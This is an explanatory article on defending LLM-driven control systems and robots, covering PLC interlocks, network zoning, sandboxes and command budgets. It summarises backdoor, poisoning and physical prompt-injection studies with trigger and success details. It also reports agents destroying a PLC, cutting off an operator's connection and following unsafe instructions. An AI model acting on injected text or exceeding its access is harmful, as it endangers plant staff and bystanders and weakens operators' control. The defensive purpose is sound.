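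The server itself can be the weak point. Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries in the summer of 2025. Among those on the four registries that only link to code hosted elsewhere, they found 833 servers with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. They also found 516 listings that pointed to deleted or renamed GitHub accounts whose old names a stranger could register. Anyone who installs a control-system server from such a listing could give a stranger's code access to the plant.

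*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) evaluated seven applications and found that five had no fixed rules for checking the tool descriptions they received. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification does not require such checks. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

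Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tried to measure how much MCP itself adds to the danger. They ran 847 attack scenarios against the same tools with and without MCP, and the success rate was 52.8% with it and 26.4% without. Their models date from 2024, and newer ones resist injected instructions better, so the absolute figures are probably too high for current systems. The comparison still points to a structural problem, which is that text from one server can influence calls to another. They tested three ways of handling that flow:

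| Data passing between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed (the MCP default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user agrees | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

A general office assistant that fails more than a third of its tasks is not much use. The loss of usefulness is smaller in a plant, because nobody needs to summarise a salary request and write pump tags in the same session. The engineer could use one assistant for email and another for the plant, with neither able to read the other's text.

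### Limits inside the controller

The PLC is the last computer to handle a command before the pump starts, and its program can refuse that command. In 2021, a volunteer project published the *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices*. Fluchs (2021), in *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*, explains that a PLC is well placed to detect a wrong value because its programmers have built knowledge of the process into it and it gets direct feedback from the equipment. Twelve of the 20 practices protect the integrity of the PLC's logic, variables or signals.

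Practice 8 is the most relevant to AI assistants. Operators type values into a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI), which usually rejects those out of range. Inst Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* (2021) advises repeating the check in the PLC, because an attacker can send values to the PLC without using the screen. An assistant that writes through an interface of its own may also bypass the screen and its limits. In the article's example, a valve setting may run from 0 to 100, and the PLC replaces anything else with 0:

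```
IF V1 < 0 OR V1 > 100 THEN
    V1 := 0;
END_IF;
```

Whether zero is a safe value depends on the valve, although the article calls it "presumably" safe. Closing a valve that supplies cooling water could be the most dangerous option. As an alternative, the article suggests keeping the last correct value and logging the event. MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) likewise recommends a predetermined safe value or a known safe state, with a log entry or an alert. It links this measure to the input-validation requirements of IEC 62443, the international standard for industrial control system security.

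A range check does nothing for a pump with two states. The PLC needs a rule about when the pump may run, which engineers call an interlock. A simplified one for the pump in the story would be:

```
pump_on := pump_request AND phase_allows_pump AND outlet_valve_open;
```

The assistant can write only to `pump_request`. The pump starts only if the other two conditions also hold, so the hidden instruction in the PDF would have had no physical effect during the wrong phase. The same rule would block a model's mistaken request for this pump in that phase.

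This protection fails if the assistant can also write to `phase_allows_pump`. Automation World's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* includes reserving blocks of registers for particular functions, partly to block writes from outside. The PLC should calculate the phase from its own sensors and keep the result where no tool server can change it.

Some signals should never be on together, such as the commands to run a motor forwards and in reverse. PLC programmers often do not prevent this, according to Inst Tools, which recommends an alarm and, where rapid switching could damage equipment, a delay between commands. The delay is also useful when an AI agent quickly retries a rejected command. It is also good practice to time each operation. If moving an object from A to B should take 5 seconds, a much longer or shorter movement should trigger an alarm.

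These rules catch only the errors the programmer anticipated. A valve setting of 80 passes the range check even if today's batch needs 30. Catching that error requires knowing what the batch needs or predicting how the setting will affect the process, as some power-grid systems do by running simulations before releasing a command. Fluchs also points out that the list doesn't cover authentication and advises against relying on PLC code for every security problem.

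### Zones and read-only access

IEC 62443 asks plant owners to group equipment into zones with similar security needs and to control the connections, called conduits, between zones. A typical plant keeps its PLCs in one zone and its office computers in another, with a firewall in between. Intruders commonly exploit weak separation, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists among the weaknesses that let them move from office networks to operational ones.

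The desktop assistant in the pump demonstration gets around this arrangement without breaking into anything, because it connects the two zones by reading outside email and having a working connection to the control system. A firewall that allows the MCP server to reach WinCC will also let through the hidden instruction's command. Under the rule that David C passes on, the plant owner should treat the assistant as part of the least trustworthy zone it reads from.

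The most detailed official advice on this is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies place LLMs mostly on business networks, where they can work on data exported from the plant, and describe simpler predictive models as the typical choice closer to the machines. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no persistent connection back in.

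An assistant with read-only access could still have answered most of an engineer's questions, because reading temperatures and spotting trends requires only a copy of the data. The strength of a read-only restriction depends on where it is enforced. An option in the MCP server's settings is the weakest form, because anyone who can edit the settings can reverse it. A control system account without write permission is stronger, provided the server cannot reach the PLCs by another route. If data can only travel out of the control system, the assistant has no connection through which to send a command.

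Read-only access does not prevent every bad command, because a person may issue one on the assistant's advice. The agencies warn that a model can invent plausible data and mislead operators. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate temperature and vibration sensors and their own senses.

For systems that do control equipment, the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI fails, and logs that identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine. In the pump story, a log that recorded only the engineer's account would have led investigators to the engineer.

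Having a human in the loop is not enough if that person clicks "always accept", as the engineer did. The agencies suggest tying human intervention to safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state, which would also keep approval requests rare.

### When the controller itself fails

In 2026, an AI agent destroyed a PLC that its users had deliberately given it to work on. The security company Forescout had connected Claude Opus 4.6 to a WAGO controller as part of its research. The agent was writing small programs, running them on the device and exploring its memory. One program wrote to an area that corresponded to flash, the memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and this permanently disabled the controller. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the destruction as accidental.

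The researchers had not asked for that write, and no attacker had interfered. Forescout concludes that the more immediate danger is "an authorized agent taking the wrong action on a physical system", rather than an agent that decides to attack one. The evidence is a single accident during offensive research, in which the agent had far deeper access than an assistant that sets tags. The accident does show that an agent's mistake can be irreversible, so a confirmation prompt or log that appears only after the write is too late to prevent the damage.

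The checks described above would not have prevented the loss, because Claude's code ran beneath the PLC's own program, where no range check or interlock written in that program could stop it. Forescout suggests that stronger separation between the device's services and its hardware might have limited the damage, and that a debugger, which lets an engineer inspect the memory directly, would have made the failed programs easier to diagnose.

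A simulated device would have protected the hardware, but it might not have revealed the danger, because a simulation reproduces only the behaviour its author knew about. CISA and its partners recommend starting on test infrastructure, then moving to more realistic equipment outside production, including real hardware. Forescout's controller was not running anything when it failed.

If a controller fails while the line is running, it can no longer stop the pump or enforce its interlocks. Hazardous plants therefore have a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process. For example, a PLC might stop filling a tank at 90% of its capacity. A float switch at 95%, wired to a relay that cuts the pump's power, prevents an overflow even if the PLC has failed or is acting on a false command.

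The safety system has to be truly independent of the control system. If it takes its level reading from the same PLC, a false reading disables both. If engineers can change its limits from the workstation where the assistant runs, the assistant might be able to change them too. The safest connection lets the control system read the safety system's status but not write to it.

The firmest advice from CISA and its partners is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Their reason is that LLMs are unreliable and tend to invent information, so the advice would hold even if prompt injection were solved. It also rules out using a second LLM as the safety system to review the first one's commands. A reviewing model may be useful for other purposes, but it should not replace the float switch.

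Even a well-designed safety system covers only the hazards its designers identified. The pump in the story damaged machines by running at the wrong time while the tank was nowhere near full, so the float switch would not have stopped it. The interlock in the PLC was meant to prevent this.

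## A robot that carries out whatever plan the model sends

Robots that take spoken or typed instructions often use an LLM to translate them. When someone says "move forward", the model writes a short JSON command, and a program passes it to the motors. The commands often travel over ROS 2, a robotics framework in which programs called nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. A mobile robot that listens to a velocity topic drives at the speed it receives there.

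For *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Mingyang Xie and Jin Wei-Kocsis of Purdue University built this design with three nodes. One takes the user's text, one runs the LLM, and one converts the model's JSON into a velocity message and publishes it. "Move forward" produces this command:

```
{"linear_x": 1.0, "angular_z": 0.0, "duration": 1.0}
```

The fields hold the forward speed, the turning speed and the number of seconds. For a left turn, the forward speed is 0.0 and the turning speed is 1.57, which in ROS 2's usual units is a quarter turn per second. No component between the model and the motors checks whether the user wanted a left turn.

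### A backdoor that issues ordinary commands

Robot builders often adapt a general model to their own commands by training an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, and developers share adapters in open repositories. Xie and Wei-Kocsis assume that an attacker publishes an adapter containing a backdoor and that a builder installs it unknowingly. In this scenario, the attacker has no access to the robot, its network or its users. The backdoor activates when an instruction contains a trigger phrase, and the phrase in this study was ordinary enough for a user to say by chance.

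They trained adapters for four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the trigger led to a left turn whatever the user had asked for. They tried two places for the poison:

- **In the reasoning.** The model first wrote its intention in plain words, and the poisoned examples changed those words. The trigger worked on the words, but when the software then asked for the JSON command, the model usually went back to the user's original request and the robot did as it was told.
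- **In the JSON.** The poisoned examples linked the trigger directly to the JSON for a left turn. The robot turned left in an average of 83% of triggered trials, in the Turtlesim simulator and on a physical robot car.

The first result offers a builder little protection, because an attacker who knows the command format will use the second method instead, and ROS 2 command formats are often public.

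Without the trigger, the compromised models carried out more than 93% of commands correctly, compared with nearly 100% before the poisoning, and still responded in under a second. A builder who tested the adapter with ordinary commands might notice a few more errors and blame the small model. Such tests would reveal the backdoor only if they included the trigger phrase.

### Why schema validation passes the command

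The hijacked command has the three expected fields, each containing a number, and the numbers are the same as in a left turn the user requested, so it passes both a type check and a range check. Replacing the numbers with a list of four permitted moves would not help, because "turn left" has to be on the list. ROS 2's optional authentication has the same limit as signed messages had in the pump attack, because the command does come from the expected sender.

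As with fault (b) in the heating example, the command is wrong only because it doesn't match the user's request, and schema validation does not take the request as input. For a toy car with four moves, a short program could look for "forward" or "left" in the user's sentence and compare it with the JSON, but a robot that simple hardly needs an LLM. The comparison becomes difficult once people can phrase requests freely, which is the reason for using a model.

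Limits in the robot's own controller still reduce the harm, as an interlock would have for the pump. A robot that stops for obstacles, for example, won't drive into a wall.

### A trigger word that changes one step of a plan

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in a planner that gives robots the steps for household tasks (*MuTRAP*, 2025, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026). They targeted the soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers that a robot sends to a shared LLM ahead of each task to adapt it to the robot's job. The attacker poisons the training of this block and leaves the LLM unchanged, so inspecting the LLM would not reveal the backdoor.

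In the demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base received a request to serve an apple, with a trigger word added. It put the apple on a cutting board and picked up a toy knife as usual, but the last step of its plan was to cut a toy hand on the table.

Across seven models, the trigger produced the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of test plans, and at least 99.4% of plans without the trigger were clean. Al Nahian and colleagues also ran ordinary plans from five of the models in VirtualHome, a household simulator. For all five, the average success rate over six tasks was slightly higher after the attack, although results on individual tasks rose or fell a lot. A buyer comparing averages would have had no reason to avoid the compromised planner. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the attack's high success rates are for written plans. The test on a physical robot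 showed only that such a plan can be executed.

A stricter schema could catch this command by letting the "cut" action accept only items on a list of foods, so a plan to cut a hand would fail the check. The same defence blocked the semicolon in the heating example by allowing only listed rooms. This defence fails when the harmful plan uses only permitted actions and objects.

### Harm spread over harmless steps

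*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the same Binghamton group, gives the example of a robot that puts a container of medicine in a box while preparing to serve coffee, then later throws the box away. Each step is a normal part of tidying, and the medicine is lost only because one follows the other, so a gate that checks each command separately will pass both.

In a second example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. A reviewer has to remember what the cup held to recognise the danger. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) raises the same concern about general coding agents that drive robot arms with a shell, files and web access, because they can combine individually harmless calls into a harmful result.

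PROTEA is a reviewer with a memory. It works through a plan as follows:

1. It removes from the description of the room every object that the plan does not involve.
2. An LLM acting as judge receives the next action, the state of the remaining objects and the list of earlier actions, and labels the action malicious or not.
3. If the label is "malicious", the robot halts and the planner has to find another plan.
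4. Otherwise, a further LLM call updates the description. After the first step of the example, it should record that the medicine is in the box.

When the plan reaches the rubbish bin, the judge has a record of what the box contains, provided the LLM has updated the description correctly. If the LLM leaves out the medicine, the last step looks harmless again. For plans written as symbolic actions, ordinary code could track which object is inside which, and refuse to discard any container that holds an item on a protected list. That would be more reliable for medicine, keys and wallets, but it would not cover the bleach until someone wrote a rule for liquids. Altaweel and colleagues use an LLM because hand-written rules need expert knowledge and transfer badly to new settings.

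### Messages altered on the way

An attacker can also alter the messages between the model and the robot without changing the model itself. Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, built a vacuum robot from a commercial cleaner, a Raspberry Pi computer and a connection to ChatGPT. Their attacker could intercept, insert and alter JSON messages in both directions. Two of the four attack scenarios manipulated the model's input, and the other two its output. With three versions of ChatGPT, the attacks bypassed safety rules, overrode motor commands and gave the user false reports about what the robot was doing.

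Encrypted and authenticated connections are the standard defence, and they work better here than against a backdoor because the altered message comes from the wrong party. A reviewer on the server approves a command before it crosses the network and cannot detect a change made afterwards, so the robot has to verify that the command it received is the one the reviewer approved. Some designs therefore bind each approval to one exact command. False reports are harder to deal with, because a person watching a status screen may see nothing wrong and leave the robot running.

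### Printed text in front of the camera

Robots increasingly use vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can treat words in an image as instructions. An attacker can therefore give a robot commands just by putting a piece of paper with written instructions where its camera will see it.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, measured how often this works. At the Singapore University of Technology and Design, they photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets from above. They sent each photograph to a model with a command, such as placing a fruit in the blue basket, and the model returned a plan in JSON. They put 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting on the table, in three layouts and with three versions of the command, and ran every combination ten times on each of three models, for a total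 of 5,670 trials.

The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed the destination. Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels always failed, but those claiming to come from an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Gemini followed the notes in 41.2% of trials when the command stated the full sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when it named only the basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives a hostile note something to overwrite.

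In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The models registered the user's command but gave the note priority. Qwen's low figure may not reflect better judgement. Its explanations for failed attacks usually didn't mention the note, so a more conspicuous note might succeed more often.

These models are one or two generations old, and no robot moved in the experiment. Two other groups put signs in front of vehicles. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with an attacker who knew neither the user's question nor the system's internals, and who chose the text's wording and position in advance. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used software to optimise the wording and appearance of its signs. The success rates for that study come from The Decoder's *A printed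 sign can hijack a self-driving car* and The Brighter Side of News' *Simple printed signs can hijack self-driving cars and robots*.

| Study | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of a sorting table, three models | 5.0% to 29.4% |
| Ling and colleagues | Simulated environments, ten models | 70% to 98% |
| Ling and colleagues | Ground vehicle with a camera | Over 80% |
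| Burbano and colleagues | Drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 68.1% (92% in a closed-loop simulation) |
| Burbano and colleagues | Driving model | 81.8% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Tracking an object from the air | Up to 95.5% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Small robot vehicle with printed signs | Over 87% |

The rates are not comparable across studies because the Singapore group averaged over 20 fixed notes, including weak ones, while the other two searched for text that works. The higher rates are the better guide to what a determined attacker can achieve, and the lower ones to how well a crude sign works.

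Masking all text in the picture stopped every attack in the Singapore tests, across 5,400 trials. It would also prevent the robot from reading medicine labels, shelf numbers and warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o that ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning when told to box a toy rabbit. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. A robot that shares a building with people has to take some signs into account, so its designers have to decide what a sign may change. One workable rule is that text in the scene can make the robot stop or ask, but can never give it a new destination. An attacker could still use signs to halt it.

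### Where the check is missing

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, by Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, maps these attack routes for a ground robot whose planning runs on a nearby "edge" server and whose LLM runs in the cloud. The researchers diagrammed every data flow and looked for threats at the six points where data crosses into or out of a protected part of the system. The table matches these crossings with the attacks described above.

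| Crossing | What passes | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Instructions, status reports | Trigger word, hostile instruction |
| Edge server and cloud LLM | Prompts, plans | Altered JSON, backdoored model |
| Fixed camera and edge server | Video | Printed text |
| Outside services and the planner | Maps, weather, tool results | Instructions hidden in a result |
| Edge server and robot | Commands, sensor data | Altered or replayed command |
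| Robot and surroundings | Movement, sensor readings | Printed text, faked sensor signals |

The researchers left poisoned training data and model supply chains out of their analysis, so the backdoored model is an addition. It still belongs in the second row because its plans arrive by the same route as any other plan.

They then follow three attack chains from the malicious input to the robot's movement. One begins with a hostile instruction from a user, and another with text in view of the fixed camera. In the third, the cloud LLM consults an outside service on its own initiative and receives a poisoned answer. The edge server never sees that exchange, so it cannot block the attack by filtering its own inputs.

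All three chains end with the edge server sending a command to the robot. The user interface checks only the form of the instruction, the prompt builder assembles whatever it receives, the next component relays whatever the LLM returns, and the dispatcher turns the plan into commands. None of these components independently checks whether the plan is safe, a gap that Nagaraja and colleagues call the absence of a "semantic firewall". Their paper analyses a model architecture and reports no experiments, but the Purdue robot car had the same gap, and commands passed through without a safety check.

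A check at the dispatcher or on the robot itself covers every chain because it works however the bad plan arose. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, likewise advises keeping a model's reasoning separate from safety-critical execution.

Without such a check, safety depends on whether the planner refuses unsafe instructions. Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that in 2024 researchers used an automated method to get three LLM-driven robot systems to take harmful actions, with a 100% success rate. Current models often follow unsafe instructions without being jailbroken. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six frontier models controlling a two-armed robot four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. No model refused any of the other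 three instructions more than once in 20 trials, although following some of those instructions could have started a fire.

### A second model as the reviewer

Another LLM is the obvious candidate for the missing check, since it can compare a free-form request with a plan and doesn't need a rule for every hazard. Three of the studies above tested an LLM in this role.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis placed a separate model, Llama-3-8B, between the LLM node and the control node. This model received the user's instruction and the proposed JSON, and blocked the command if the two did not match. The attack success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on legitimate commands. But the time from instruction to movement rose from under one second to 8 to 9 seconds.

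One triggered command in five still reached the motors. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, because a reviewer that blocks a command once may well block the same command again.

The delay matters more for some commands than others. Each command in the Purdue study ran for one second, so the car waited for the next one. A robot that drives at one metre per second until it is told to stop would travel another 8 or 9 metres while the reviewer checked the stop command, so a gate should let a ground robot's stop command through at once. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but an attacker could still slow down a reviewer that reads text in the scene. According to Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026), researchers at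 Michigan Technological University used printed text to make a robot's model reason at length, which slowed it nearly sevenfold in the worst case. When a reviewer runs out of time, the gate should therefore refuse the command.

Altaweel and colleagues tested reviewers on HarmPlan, a dataset they made by hiding 91 harmful behaviours in ordinary household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six LLMs first judged each plan as a whole. For every model, at least 90% of alarms were justified (precision), but the share of harmful plans caught (recall) ranged from 50.7% to 95.5%.

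PROTEA's step-by-step review raised recall substantially for the three models that had missed most. For the other three, it mainly added false alarms:

| Reviewing model | Precision, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, whole plan | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

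When they checked one action at a time, these models flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. Step-by-step review still helped with lost belongings such as keys and phones, the category where the models did worst. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate". That description is fair for a test set with many malicious plans, but in a home almost every plan is innocent, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false and residents would learn to dismiss them.

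The Singapore group used a separate call to ask the same vision-language model whether the plan followed the original command. This cut successful attacks by 85% for GPT-4o, 90% for Gemini and 100% for Qwen. A few attacks still succeeded, and the reviewing model was given the same photograph, with the note in it. The sorting task could be checked without the photograph, because a mismatch between "blue basket" in the command and "green basket" in the plan is visible in the text. A reviewer that never sees the scene cannot follow instructions written in it.

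A reviewer that checks the plan without seeing the image can miss errors in identifying objects. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) examines household robots in which printed text overrides the vision system's identification of an object. The plan can then match the request exactly while the gripper closes on the wrong object. Catching that error requires a second way of identifying the object, such as by its shape or weight.

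The results support using a model to review the whole plan before the robot starts, when a few seconds' delay matters little, and ordinary code to enforce speed limits, forbidden zones and obstacle stops while the robot moves. The reviewing model should be able to veto a command but never relax one of those limits. Even then, it can review three JSON fields or a list of named actions more easily than a plan written as general program code.

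## Running control programs that the model has written

A gate can check a JSON command for a left turn in full before the robot moves, but it cannot check a whole program this way, because a program may repeat commands, choose between them and respond to sensor readings not yet taken.

### Code as Policies

For robots, the method began at Google. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, to write Python for real and simulated robots. The prompt contained import lines, which showed the model what functions existed, and a few worked examples. Each example was an instruction, written as a comment, followed by code that carried it out. The user's new instruction went at the end as one more comment, and the system then worked as follows:

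1. The model continues the text with a program.
2. Software searches the program for functions that don't exist yet and has the model write them. It then searches the new functions in the same way.
3. A filter rejects the program if it contains an import statement, a name that starts with two underscores, or a call to `exec` or `eval`, Python's functions for running text as code.
4. Python runs the program together with a set of functions that it may call. Some report where objects are, and others move the robot, for instance by placing one object on another.
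5. The movement functions pass targets to the robot's controller.

A program in this style might look like this:

```
# push the box until it reaches the wall
while distance("box", "wall") > 0.01:
    push("box", metres=0.05)
```

The model finishes writing the program before the robot starts pushing the box. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) explains that the program's code then determines what runs next. In this example, the robot keeps pushing until the camera software reports a distance of a centimetre or less. If that software loses sight of the box and keeps returning an old position, the robot will keep pushing, even though a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the code.

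The filter in step 3 is a list of known-bad items, but it omits Python's function for opening files, which any program can call unless the developer removes it. The set of functions in step 4 protects better because it gives the program only the movements that somebody chose to include.

In simulated tabletop tests with unfamiliar instructions and objects, Code as Policies, which has an LLM write control programs, succeeded in 80% of long tasks, compared with 64% for an LLM that planned in words. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible, and that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

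### A program for a laboratory robot

In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), an AI system called SBL tested mixtures for making cadmium sulfide on an Opentrons OT-2, a robot that moves liquids between small wells with a pipette. SBL queried the robot's interface to find out what was on its deck and which pipette and tips were available, then wrote a Python program for the experiment. The program passed an offline simulation and a check against the available water and tips before it ran. The run used 236 device commands and 128 tips.

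*PRISM* (2026), another system in which LLMs write OT-2 programs, gives the model a specification for the program file, which must import Opentrons' own module and define a function named `run` that the robot's software calls. Inside `run`, the program loads plates, tips and a pipette, then calls functions such as `aspirate`, which draws a given volume from a given well, and `dispense`. The robot's software turns these calls into motor movements, so the hardware receives a series of ordinary pipetting commands, whatever loops and conditions produced them.

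But the file is still ordinary Python, and a specification in a prompt cannot prevent the model from importing something else. A designer can avoid this problem by not running generated code. In *Vega*, Al-Safi, Ibrahim and Steenson (2025) connected an LLM to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, that operates a fan, lights and a servo motor. The model can only choose from functions that the researchers wrote beforehand, such as switching a light or turning the motor to an angle. The system could still handle conditional requests, such as taking a photograph if the temperature was above 20 °C.

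Vega's model has to make a separate call for each step, which takes time. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of AI-written programs for physical equipment, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot arm can hold still while it waits for a model, but a drone has to keep flying. Where the robot can wait, choosing one step at a time may work better. The system in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* returns control to the model between steps. In a comparison that Li and colleagues report, a program written in advance completed 24% of tasks, while two agents that chose each step after seeing the last result completed 56%. Choosing one step at a time also lets a gate intervene between steps.

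### Why general-purpose code is the widest opening

A program in a general-purpose language can use anything its host computer offers. For example, a tank-filling program running on the computer that controls the valve could read files that contain passwords, change the settings file that holds the valve's limits, or contact other machines on the network. It could also write directly to the valve's port, bypassing the function that checks each command. These things can happen without an attacker, such as when a model trying to fix an error edits whichever file seems to be causing it.

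In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a coding agent broad freedom to control a robot. The agent gets a terminal on the robot's computer, documentation for ROS 2, a file describing the robot's sensors and limits, and a few sample programs. It identifies the robot, saves camera images as files and writes programs that measure positions from them. It then writes others that send commands to the robot's controllers through ROS 2.

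With Claude Opus 5, the agent completed 99.0% of trials on one simulated benchmark and 87.0% on another, without any robot-specific training. When fitting a nut onto a peg, it succeeded every time because its open access let it use the robot's force readings. Three systems with predefined functions succeeded in at most 9% of trials.

All of these trials took place in simulation, and the simulator paused while the agent was thinking. The failures included movements that would have hit the table. The agent sometimes wrote its own force limits and stopping conditions, but nothing guaranteed that it would include them or get them right. Chu and colleagues therefore want physical robots to have motion limits, collision checks and emergency stops that work independently of the agent's code.

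An agent with a terminal can also disrupt the computer it runs on. Li and colleagues describe a preliminary run of RHO, another system that uses coding agents, in which the agent cut off its operator's connection and started so many processes that it overwhelmed the computer.

### The layers of a sandbox

A sandbox for control programs needs several layers, because each one leaves something open:

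| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | Language features, functions and libraries | Library functions that do more than the designer realised |
| Container or virtual machine | Files, memory, processes and hardware ports | Anything the owner connects to it, such as a shared folder |
| Blocked network access | Contact with other machines, including other controllers | The one connection that the program needs |
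| Device channel | Device functions and their permitted values | The physical effects of permitted calls |

A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own kernel. The virtual machine isolates the program better but uses more memory and usually starts more slowly. Either can limit the number of processes, which would have contained the runaway RHO agent.

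The device channel is a separate program that runs outside the sandbox and has the only connection to the equipment. When the model's program requests a two-second valve opening, for example, the channel validates the call before passing the command on. The channel keeps the limits and the device's password where the model's program cannot read or edit them.

The channel gives no protection if the program has another route to the device. On a ROS 2 robot without access controls, for example, a container sharing the robot's network could publish directly to the velocity topic. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) identifies this weakness in the SINT Protocol, which authorises commands between an LLM and a robot or drone. SINT supports network isolation but does not enforce it, so whoever installs the system has to set it up.

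Programs have escaped from sandboxes before, so the computer outside should hold as little of value as possible.

Even a perfect sandbox protects only the computer that runs the program. Li and colleagues stress that a program can follow every software rule and still order a dangerous movement.

Ending the program may not stop the machine. A robot may keep driving at the last speed it received, so its controller needs a watchdog, a timer that halts the motors when new commands stop arriving. For the same reason, the channel should offer a single function that opens a valve for a set time, and the controller should close it. If opening and closing were separate functions, the valve would stay open if the program crashed between the two calls.

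### A loop that overfills a tank

Suppose a valve lets half a litre of water a second into an empty 60-litre tank, and the device channel permits openings of up to 5 seconds. The model writes this program:

```
for i in range(100):
    open_valve(seconds=2)
```

A program written by the model opens a valve 100 times, adding a litre to a tank each time. All 100 calls pass schema validation, but the tank is full after two minutes and the program keeps opening the valve for another 80 seconds. The repetition count may have been intended to be 10, or the program may have been written for a larger tank. The sandbox does not stop the program, because it uses only the valve, which it is permitted to control.

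To catch this error, the channel has to keep track of earlier calls. This version has a volume budget of 50 litres and a rate limit of ten openings a minute:

```
litres = seconds * 0.5
if used + litres > 50:
    refuse("volume budget spent")
elif openings_in_last_minute >= 10:
    refuse("too many openings")
else:
    used = used + litres
    send_to_valve(seconds)
```

The first ten openings take 20 seconds and add 10 litres, and the channel refuses the eleventh. If the program ignores refusals, its remaining calls all fail almost at once and the tank ends up with 10 litres. If the program waits and tries again, it gets ten more openings in each following minute, and the tank reaches 50 litres after 4 minutes and 20 seconds. From then on, the volume budget blocks every call.

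The budget prevents the overflow. With only the rate limit, a persistent program would fill the tank in 5 minutes and 20 seconds and spill water in the seventh minute. The rate limit still gives a person or a level alarm more time to react and slows down an agent that keeps retrying. The developers of FAEA, a robot system in Li and colleagues' survey, warn that persistent retrying can be hazardous near people.

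The budget has to carry over from one program to the next. When a program fails, a coding agent usually writes another, and each new program could add 50 litres if the count restarted at zero. Only a reading from a level sensor, or a person who has checked the tank, should reset the count. Two valves that feed the same tank need to share one budget. The channel should also count an opening that the valve never confirms, because the water may have flowed anyway.

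The calculation assumes a flow of half a litre a second. If the pressure rises or the valve sticks open, more water flows than the channel counts, so the tank still needs an independent float switch like the one in the plant example.

Drone researchers have tested a limit enforced outside the model. Li and colleagues cite 110 simulated attempts to make a drone leave its permitted zone. The model refused 48 of them, and DroneServer, the software between the model and the aircraft, blocked the other 62.

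### Relying on the model to refuse

The evidence suggests that designers should not count on a model to refuse to write a dangerous program. In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) gave seven models more than 400 drone instructions, some routine and others dangerous or illegal. They ran the models' code in a flight simulator, and two LLM judges scored the responses.

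Models that wrote better drone code tended to be less safe. GPT-3.5-turbo's code ran without errors in 98.51% of cases, but the model scored only 13.66% for avoiding collisions on risky instructions. CodeLlama-7B scored 99.12% for avoiding collisions but was worse at writing working code. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since code that fails to run cannot cause a collision.

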